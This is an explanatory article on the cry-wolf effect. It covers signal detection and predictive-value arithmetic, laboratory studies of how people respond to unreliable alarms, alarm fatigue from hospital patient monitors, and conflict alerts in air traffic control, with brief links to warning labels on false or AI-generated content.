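# The cry-wolf effect and warnings on false or AI-generated content

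## What the cry-wolf effect is and how it is measured

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond more slowly to an alarm, or stop responding, because earlier alarms proved false. It extends to true alarms, since people usually cannot tell at the time whether an alarm is true. The name comes from the fable, usually credited to Aesop, of a shepherd boy who shouts "wolf" for his own amusement until the villagers stop coming, and then meets a real wolf. Psychologists and engineers have studied the effect in laboratories and have looked for it in hospitals, aviation and weather forecasting.

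Readers may likewise come to disregard warnings about online content, even correct ones, if the warnings often turn out to be wrong. A content flag is any notice about the truth or origin of a post, an image or a chatbot's answer. A falsehood flag marks a claim as false, disputed or misleading. An AI label marks content as made or altered with AI, whether or not it is true. Most of the vocabulary for describing the cry-wolf effect comes from research on alarms, which is older than research on content flags.

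### Falsity, volume and repetition

In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1984) wrote of the "false alarm effect". Major and Atwood note in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"* that writers often use that name and "cry wolf" interchangeably. In Breznitz's basic experiment, volunteers expected an electric shock after three successive warnings, A, B and C. They had three minutes to take protective action, and most of those who protected themselves at all did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz was interested in both fear and protective behaviour. Later laboratory work has concentrated on behaviour, measured by how often and how fast people respond to an alarm.

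Delaying a response to a warning can matter as much as refusing to respond. A resident of Carnation, Washington, told Nautilus that after repeated false alarms from the dam sirens there, she would have waited at the next siren to find out whether it was real. She added that waiting was "probably not the right decision".

The cry-wolf effect is caused by false alarms, but from outside it can look just like alarm fatigue or habituation. Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alarms because there are so many of them, whether they are false or merely unimportant. Many of these alarms may be non-actionable, meaning that they call for no action even when they are technically correct. Habituation is a decline in attention to a signal because a person has seen it many times, even if it was right every time. Much of the evidence for habituation comes from browser warnings. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021),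 a paper on emergency alerts to mobile phones, makes a similar distinction. People who have lost trust after false alarms stop complying because they believe the next alert is false, whereas people who have grown used to an alert may ignore it without reading it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate alarm should reduce the cry-wolf effect, but it will do little for habituation if it looks and sounds the same each time. In the field, false alarms and repetition tend to occur together, since a system with many false alarms usually has many alarms. An experiment can separate them by holding the number of alarms constant and varying only whether they are true. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* (2019), researchers played a series of eight alarm calls to Western Australian magpies, either with a snake present or without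 one. Without a snake, the share of time the birds spent on the lookout fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the eighth. With a snake, it fell from 72% to 56%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both groups heard the same number of calls, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference.

### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and the danger is either present or absent, which gives four outcomes. A hit is an alarm when the danger is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm when it is absent. A miss, or false negative, is silence when the danger is present, and a correct rejection is silence when it is absent. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, give the two standard rates:

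hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do. Some writers instead use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, and the two figures can be very different. If a system sounds on only 1% of safe cases, most of its alarms may still be false.

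Every yes-or-no alarm relies on a graded measurement and goes off when that measurement reaches a threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of telling signals from noise, separates where the threshold is set from the system's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. With the same sensor, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports an experiment in which student pilots had an alert for aircraft on a conflicting course. At a neutral threshold, the alert sounded for 36 of 46 conflicts and 10 of 34 harmless passes. At a lower threshold, it sounded for 42 conflicts and 16 harmless passes, which meant six fewer misses and six more false alarms.

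Designers usually accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a "fail-safe approach" in safety-related work, in which engineers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. They reason that a miss may kill people, while a false alarm only requires someone to check it. This reasoning leaves out how false alarms affect the person doing the checking.

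### Why the same detector can be mostly right or mostly wrong

People who work with an alarm do not observe its hit rate or its false-alarm rate directly. What they learn from experience is how often an alarm turns out to be true and how often silence turns out to be safe. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct:

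PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

Both depend on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the danger is present. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

PPV = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

NPV = (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) + *b*(1 − *H*))

In the experiments reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), participants inspected containers of a chemical product with the help of an alarm that sounded for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. If 5% of 1,000 containers are faulty, the alarm sounds for 40 of the 50 faulty containers and 380 of the 950 good ones. Only 40 of the 420 alarms are true, a PPV of about 0.1. The alarm stays silent for 10 faulty containers and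 570 good ones, so 570 of the 580 silences are correct, an NPV of 0.98.

Now let 81% of the containers be faulty. There are 648 hits and 162 misses, 76 false alarms and 114 correct rejections. The PPV rises to 0.9 and the NPV drops to 0.41, so an alarm is now nearly always right and silence is wrong more often than not. The detector has not changed at all. Manzey and colleagues used five base rates between these ends, inclusive, and for each the same arithmetic gives the errors per 1,000 containers:

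| Faulty containers | PPV | NPV | False alarms per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 380 | 10 |
| 18% | 0.30 | 0.93 | 328 | 36 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 268 | 66 |
| 54% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 184 | 108 |
| 81% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 76 | 162 |

The detector in this example is poor, but a good one can also have a low PPV. If a system sounds for 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones, and one case in a thousand is dangerous, its PPV is about 0.09. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) expect a low PPV even from very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds, because the dangers that people build alarms for are usually rare.

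### Compliance, reliance and when to respond

An alarm system affects behaviour both when it sounds and when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning when it sounds, from reliance, which is treating silence as a sign that all is well. A driver complies with a collision warning system by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by no longer checking the road when it is silent. Readers may similarly take the absence of a content flag as a sign that somebody has checked a post. If they do, flagging some posts may make unflagged falsehoods more believable, which is called the implied truth effect.

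On a purely rational analysis, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. Once the alarm has sounded, for example, it no longer matters how trustworthy silence would have been.

How high must the PPV be before a response is worth making? Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a true alarm, compared with ignoring it, and *C* the cost of responding to a false one. Suppose that nothing else distinguishes true alarms from false. A response then gains *B* with probability PPV and loses *C* with probability 1 − PPV, so its expected gain is

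PPV × *B* − (1 − PPV) × *C*

which is greater than zero when

PPV > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

With equal stakes, the cut-off is 0.5, and people should respond only to alarms that are more likely true than false. If responding to a true alarm does 19 times as much good as a wasted response does harm, the cut-off falls to 0.05, and people should respond every time, even to an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten. When there is no alarm, people should still act if 1 − NPV, the chance that the silence is a miss, exceeds the same cut-off.

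Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can therefore be the correct decision, and judging it careless requires knowing the stakes as well as the PPV. Also, as long as all alarms look alike and the stakes stay the same, the best policy is to respond to every alarm or to none. Responding to some alarms at random does worse on average than the better of those two policies, except exactly at the cut-off, where every policy does equally well.

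### What people do when alarms are often false

Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings of differing PPV that interrupted a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses. Response times were short when the PPV was high and mostly long when it was low. At middle-to-low PPVs, they split into a fast cluster and a slow one. Manzey and colleagues report that immediate responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and that participants shifted to slow ones at 0.25, the lowest PPV tested. Getty's group judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the pay-offs. This suggests that a cry-wolf effect can be a fairly sensible adjustment to a poor alarm.

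The cry-wolf effect can also be measured by how often people respond to alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students neither answered every alarm nor ignored them all. They answered roughly the share they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. Bliss (1993) reports in his dissertation on the same students, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

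Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true makes poor use of that information. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The same loss occurs at a PPV of 0.25, where the better policy is to ignore every alarm. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009) describes the same habit in choices for money, even when there is no pattern to exploit. Many of the people who matched agreed that always choosing the likelier option was the better strategy once it was described to them, which suggests that they had followed an intuition without examining it.

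Averages can mislead, though, as the first of the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues shows. Of the 256 students in the series, 56 took part in this one. They worked in a simulated control room for a chemical plant, where about six containers a minute passed an inspection point. For each container, they saw a green or a red light and had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they did mental arithmetic to order supplies. Each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so the rational cut-off was a PPV of 0.5. In a training block of 100 containers, a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision, and the experimenters then told participants the alarm's true record.

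By the second block, participants responded to about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and to nearly all at 0.7 and 0.9, with a sharp rise between 0.5 and 0.7. Individuals in the three groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less behaved very differently from one another, although the averages suggest that everyone was matching their response rate to the PPV. Of the 35 people in these groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 mixed their responses and three responded to nearly all. Those who mixed their responses matched the PPV only roughly, responding to 20% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3 and 66% at 0.5, all somewhat higher than exact matching would produce. Manzey's group suggest that these participants were reluctant simply to ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise.

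The 16 participants who ignored almost every alarm benefited from the cry-wolf effect. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring every alarm is the right decision for 90% of them, and no other policy can do better without further information. Ignoring alarms also freed attention for the arithmetic task, on which the three groups with the less trustworthy alarms performed better. But the benefit depends heavily on the equal penalties for missed faults and needless reworks. If the penalty for a missed fault had been 20 times larger, the PPV cut-off for responding would have been just under 0.05, and ignoring every alarm would have been a serious mistake. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm and nobody can verify the alarm, Manzey's group recommend requiring people to respond every time, as airlines already require pilots to do for collision alerts.

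The experiment is a clean test of how people act on a PPV they know, but a weaker test of how trust declines from one false alarm to the next, because participants learned the odds beforehand and received no feedback in the main blocks. In other studies, people responded to warnings more or less than the odds justified. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the paper in which Meyer first suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance, participants partly adjusted to the warnings' validity but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026), participants ignored the warning sounds at both high and low reliability.

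### False alarms against misses

If compliance and reliance were fully separate, false alarms would damage only people's response to alarms, and misses only their trust in silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report on a study they published in a journal the following year. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and reported a failure whenever its needle left a safe range. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

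The false alarms did more harm than the misses. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect system and 0.37 with the miss-prone one. The cry-wolf effect delayed their responses, but they still agreed with 93% of true alarms. Dixon's group infer that these students were checking the gauge before responding. They were also worse at telling failures from non-failures than students with no alarm at all, while students with the miss-prone system were not clearly worse.

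More surprisingly, false alarms also affected users while the alarm was silent. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet they kept the target centred less well than users of the perfect system, even on trials with no alarm, presumably because they were still glancing at the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. One is that a false alarm is conspicuous and annoying while a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms lower people's opinion of the whole system.

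Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to rule that explanation out. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it, so that both kinds of error were equally visible. In one pair of groups, the NPV stayed at 0.9 and the PPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers measured reliance by how much a green cue reduced a student's readiness to report a target, compared with blocks that had no cues. Students relied on green cues when the PPV was 0.95 but showed no reliance on them when it was 0.75, although the green cues were equally accurate in both groups. In the other pair, the PPV stayed fixed, and changing the NPV had no effect on compliance. A difference in how visible the errors are therefore does not explain the asymmetry. The researchers suggest that people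 may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, which would make trust in the absence of a warning easier to damage than trust in a warning.

The question remains open, because Manzey and colleagues saw no such spill-over. In their first experiment, participants trusted green lights almost completely at NPVs of 0.86 and above, however many of the red lights were false. But they had not designed the study to detect spill-over, and the PPV rose whenever the NPV fell, which could have hidden it. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots complied less with an alert that was more prone to false alarms but did better at the simulated flying task, and concluded that some excess of false alarms is justified. Their low-threshold alert sounded on about half of the harmless passes, whereas the one in Dixon's experiment sounded on 80% of the harmless trials. Accepting more false alarms to keep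 misses low may be justified only when the number of false alarms is moderate.

### What a chance to check changes

In many jobs, a person who hears an alarm can check other evidence before deciding whether to respond or ignore it. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but subtracts *K* from the expected gain. The expected gain from checking is then PPV × *B* − *K*, since the person responds only to true alarms. Checking beats ignoring when the PPV is above *K*/*B*, and it beats responding immediately when the PPV is below 1 − *K*/*C*. If *K* is small enough, checking is therefore the best option over a middle range of PPVs, where an alarm leaves the most doubt. Manzey and colleagues expected their participants to behave this way.

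The second experiment had 80 students, who could call up a heat image of any container that always showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do any arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups with PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, and only two people in the second block ignored more than half. Participants in these groups checked almost every alarm, even though nine out of ten checks at 0.1 showed that the alarm was false. Immediate compliance replaced checking only at a PPV of 0.9.

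People with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions. They were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, where they more often accepted the alarm without checking. But checking also meant completing fewer supply orders. Participants in the three groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less completed about 61 per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment, and so lost about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1 there were only about four true alarms in 100 containers, so checking everything could earn at most 16 points more than ignoring everything. At that level, checking probably lost participants slightly more points than it gained them.

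Participants also treated the two kinds of error differently, although both carried the same two-point penalty. At a PPV of 0.9, many accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container, but at 0.1 they would not accept a 10% chance of letting a faulty one through. They may have assumed, as people ordinarily do, that a miss in a chemical plant is worse. Or people may find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly obeying an alarm than for wrongly ignoring one. Participants also checked more green lights (no alarm) when the NPV was lower, from zero at 0.98 to about 40% at 0.93.

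In the third experiment, each check required two readings and took about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked somewhat less overall, but the pattern across PPVs stayed the same, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

The fourth experiment, with another 60 students, went back to the quick check but added a third task, in which participants opened and closed valves in a set order to replace coolant. The cry-wolf effect returned at the lowest PPV, 0.1, where participants ignored most alarms and three of the 12 people in the group ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, participants mostly complied without checking. At an NPV of 0.93, they checked about 9% of green lights, compared with 40% among participants with the lighter workload. The demands of other tasks seem to have mattered more than the effort of a single check. Even so, checking remained the most common response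 at a PPV of 0.3, when seven in ten alarms were false.

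## Patient monitors in hospitals

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and compares each reading with an upper and a lower limit. If a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor sounds a tone or displays a message. Separate software checks the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, for abnormal rhythms. Technical alarms signal faults such as a loose electrode. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) gives the default limits for adults at one San Francisco hospital. For example, an alarm went off if the heart rate fell below 50 or rose above 130 beats a minute, or if blood oxygen fell below 90%.

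Hospitals can set alarm limits that err on the side of false alarms because nurses can easily check them. *Hospital Is Not the Home*, a paper on remote monitoring, contrasts the hospital, where examining the patient is straightforward, with the home, where a false alarm may wake the patient or send out a paramedic unnecessarily. Sensitive limits give a low positive predictive value and a high negative predictive value, which one study cited in *Attitude of resident doctors towards intensive care units’ alarm settings* put at 27% and 99%. Staff also often set limits out of habit. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* reports that they commonly leave the manufacturer's presets in place or keep the limits from the previous shift.

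### False alarms and alarms that need no action

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units during March 2013. There were 2,558,760, most of them silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems, using all seven ECG leads (recordings of the heart from different angles) and any traces of blood pressure and oxygen. They classed 88.8% as false.

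Some types of alarm were much more reliable than others. Of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, 32% were false. The figure was 67% for asystole, the absence of any heartbeat, and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Ordinary movements such as toothbrushing could look like a lethal rhythm in all but one lead. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, heartbeats were visible in at least one lead, so software that used every lead might have avoided most of them.

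A single patient, whose ECG signal was weak in most leads, set off 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the typical patient. But even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Even with better detection, many alarms would be correct but require no action. Under published guidelines, ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, does not warrant drug treatment in hospital if it lasts less than 30 seconds. Drew's group counted 168 true alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. The other 156 alarms were correct but gave staff nothing to treat, much as a correct AI label may give readers no information they need. Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart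 rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, distinguished valid alarms from actionable ones at a children's hospital. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the child's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a child's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On a general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable.

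### Whether exposure slows nurses

Alarm fatigue came to wide attention in the United States in 2010, when the press reported a patient's death at a prestigious medical centre. According to Drew and colleagues, the monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

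Bonafide's team looked for the effect in everyday work by filming 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for 210 hours in all. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, the team timed how long a nurse took to enter or to look in through a door or window. Potentially critical alarms were those of any type that can signal danger to life, including all alarms for a vital sign outside its limits. The team compared these response times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

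| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in past two hours | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 75% (minutes) | Response time in regression model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
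| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward from the lowest exposure to the highest. But the ward's median response time was slightly shorter at the highest exposure than at the lowest. The slowing there came from a minority of very late responses, and the highest-exposure group had only 58 alarms, so a few patients could account for it. Few alarms were actionable, so most of the response times measured were for alarms that did not need a response.

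In 2017, Bonafide and other researchers published a larger study from the same hospital, using 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The hospital's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, gives an average response time of seven minutes overall but under one minute for actionable alarms. Bonafide took this to mean that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. However, 50 alarms is a small sample, and some probably came from children the nurses were already worried about.

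Nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They were also faster if they:

- had less than a year's experience
- had only one patient to look after
- had already responded to an alarm from the same child
- were looking after a child with complex needs, or one with no family at the bedside.

Responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. The newest nurses' quick responses are consistent with a cry-wolf effect that builds up over years, but experienced nurses may just be better at recognising alarms that can wait. The hospital does not list the number of recent non-actionable alarms as a predictor, although it was correlated with response times in 2015.

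In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from two months in three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% of the alarms were technical. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms on the monitor, such as those for asystole, and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones, such as those for a moderately fast heart rate.

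Staff took longer to respond when there were more alarms, especially to low-severity ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the median response time for high-severity alarms, but only 4.8 to add one second for low-severity alarms. Staff seem to have put the most serious alarms first and let the others wait. A nurse interviewed for the study mentioned "the boy who cried wolf", but the researchers could not tell which alarms were false, so their figures relate response time only to the number of alarms. They also did not measure how many alarms each nurse heard.

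### How strong the causal evidence is

The evidence that frequent alarms slow nurses' responses is weak. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), Paine, Goel and colleagues found 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. Only two tested whether nurses responded more slowly when exposed to more alarms. One was Bonafide's 2015 study. In the other, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult surgical ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest.

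Voepel-Lewis's group also looked at false alarms separately and found no link with response time. Their result therefore suggests alarm fatigue, or something else about patients with many alarms, more than a cry-wolf effect. But they studied only 710 alarms, so they could have missed a modest effect of false ones.

Workload is the most obvious alternative explanation for slow responses. Very sick patients set off more alarms and also need more care, and a nurse busy with one patient cannot go to another. The 2015 study by Bonafide's team had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload. In the Swedish departments, staff linked frequent alarms to crowding, which also left them less time to respond. Slow responses could also cause false alarms, since a nurse who is slow to replace a loose sensor will get more false alarms from it.

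Nurses also know things that the monitor does not measure. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers shadowed nine nurses, who explained their thinking aloud as alarms went off. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside a room, most often because the context was reassuring, for example when a medical team was already with the child. Only 14 of the 207 recorded responses involved a need for treatment. A nurse who stays away for such a reason is cross-checking the alarm, as volunteers did in the laboratory when they could inspect a container before acting on its alarm.

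Nurses can check an alarm by waiting to see whether it continues. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed ten infants in private rooms in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit. When a critical alarm sounded and no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. But the median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, so many ended before anyone could have got there. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm continued. Nurses also came sooner to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. In a survey at the same unit, most nurses considered critical alarms clinically relevant, yet only 23% said they went to the room immediately. Before going, nurses looked at their handheld devices and considered what they knew about the infant.

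Most of the 20 Beijing nurses and nurse managers interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) said that how quickly they responded to an alarm depended on its possible consequences. Such judgements can go wrong when there are few emergencies. One manager admitted to sometimes paying less attention because harm seemed so rare. This is an example of the cry-wolf effect, although interviews cannot show how often it delays a response that matters.

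### Remedies

Researchers could also test the causal claim by reducing the number of alarms and measuring whether nurses respond faster to the true alarms that remain. For the eight studies of remedies in their review, Paine and colleagues report changes in alarm counts and, for five of the studies, safety, but not response times.

Widening the alarm limits is the simplest way to reduce alarms, but *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude* warns that it probably makes monitoring less safe by making it less sensitive. Paine's group describe a randomised trial in a recovery room that supports this. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients had a true low-oxygen episode lasting more than a minute, compared with 2% under the usual limit. Presumably some of the 6% would have received help sooner if the alarm had gone off at 90%.

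A delay suppresses alarms for problems that quickly correct themselves. From the same trial's data, the researchers estimated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit, but would have postponed detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen. The right delay depends on the condition. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting 10 seconds would have eliminated 85% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms. They rejected a 30-second wait because every episode that lasted that long in their data was a cardiac arrest.

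Combining the two measures can greatly reduce the number of alarms. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* compares three monitor configurations, which produced 4.2, 83.0 and 320.6 alarms per 24 hours of monitoring. Nurses were exposed to alarms for 3.6 minutes per shift with the first configuration and 5.3 hours with the last. In another study in Paine's review, a hospital ward introduced oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays, and recorded only four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. Patients may have benefited mainly from the extra monitoring, but the result still shows that a monitoring system can be quiet without obviously making patients less safe.

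Hospitals can also silence alarms for conditions that never need treatment. After a study by Drew and colleagues, their hospital replaced the audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a generally well-tolerated heart rhythm, with a text message. The researchers expected this change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. It adds little risk, because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm even when the alarm is true.

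Better electrodes and wires reduce false and technical alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. Two hospital units that changed electrodes daily had 46% fewer alarms per bed, although the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the drop. In a randomised trial, disposable lead wires produced 29% fewer alarms for lost signals than reusable ones, but about as many for interference. This approach has limits, since Drew's group rated the ECG signal as poor in only 9% of the false alarms it studied.

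Many hospitals have tried several measures at once. On one children's ward, a programme that included wider alarm limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier removal of unnecessary monitors cut alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and staff missed no sudden deteriorations. Other results are less impressive. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) describes one project in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%, and another in which alarms increased after staff tailored the limits to each patient. It also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on alarm frequency. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found no good evidence that combined programmes work better than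 single measures, or that the improvements last.

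## Collision alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts, but the main study of their responses found no cry-wolf effect. The study examined conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. The minimum distance, called separation, depends on the airspace, the altitude and the types of aircraft. Controllers also receive minimum safe altitude warnings when an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, for the terrain and buildings below it. Both alerts appear on the radar display, and in some facilities they also make a sound. The controller then decides whether to radio the pilots.

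### How a projected path triggers a false alert

Both alerts depend on a forecast of where an aircraft will be. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reduce the software to a few steps. Designers choose a safe distance *D* and a look-ahead time *T*, which must be long enough for controllers and pilots to deal with most dangerous situations. The software projects each aircraft's position from the present to *T* seconds ahead. At each projected position, it calculates the distance between the two aircraft, or between one aircraft and an obstruction. It gives an alert if

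projected distance ≤ *D*

at any point in that period.

Suppose that two aircraft at the same altitude are flying straight towards each other at 480 knots each, *D* is 5 nautical miles and *T* is 75 seconds. They are closing at 16 nautical miles a minute, so the alert goes off when they are 25 nautical miles apart. If one of them is due to turn away 12 seconds later, there was never any danger, but software without access to the flight plan cannot take the turn into account.

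Choosing the look-ahead time *T* is much like choosing an alarm threshold. A longer time produces more false alerts, while a shorter one makes more of the true alerts come too late. The false alerts increase because more aircraft will turn, climb or level off after the alert and before any conflict. Allendoerfer's group estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognise an alert and instruct the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond.

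### Responses at five control centres

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts. The alerts came from five US centres that handle en route traffic, meaning aircraft flying between airport areas. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), describes how they coded the tracks. They counted an alert as true if the aircraft were heading for a loss of separation, and counted any change in trajectory visible in the track as a response. They also recorded the controller's response time and whether the aircraft lost separation.

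Overall, 45% of the alerts were false (47% of 497 alerts in the conference version). The share ranged from 28% at one centre (PPV 0.72) to 58% at another (PPV 0.42).

Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts. This alone does not show a cry-wolf effect, because a false alert needs no response. If controllers acted on every true alert and no false ones, they would leave 28 of every 100 alerts unanswered at the first centre and 58 at the second. A cry-wolf effect would appear in responses to true alerts, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or took longer to act on them. Aircraft did not lose separation more often at those centres either.

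### Independent knowledge of the traffic

The researchers' explanation is that controllers do not depend on the alert to find conflicts. They watch the same aircraft on the same display, and they know about planned turns and the instructions they have just given. They often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off.

Voice recordings support this. Allendoerfer and colleagues listened to radio traffic from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it, in both en route airspace and the busier airspace around airports. Controllers responded to 394 of the aircraft involved in conflict alerts, and for 67% of these they responded before the alert. When they told a pilot about nearby traffic before the alert, the median lead time was 95 seconds.

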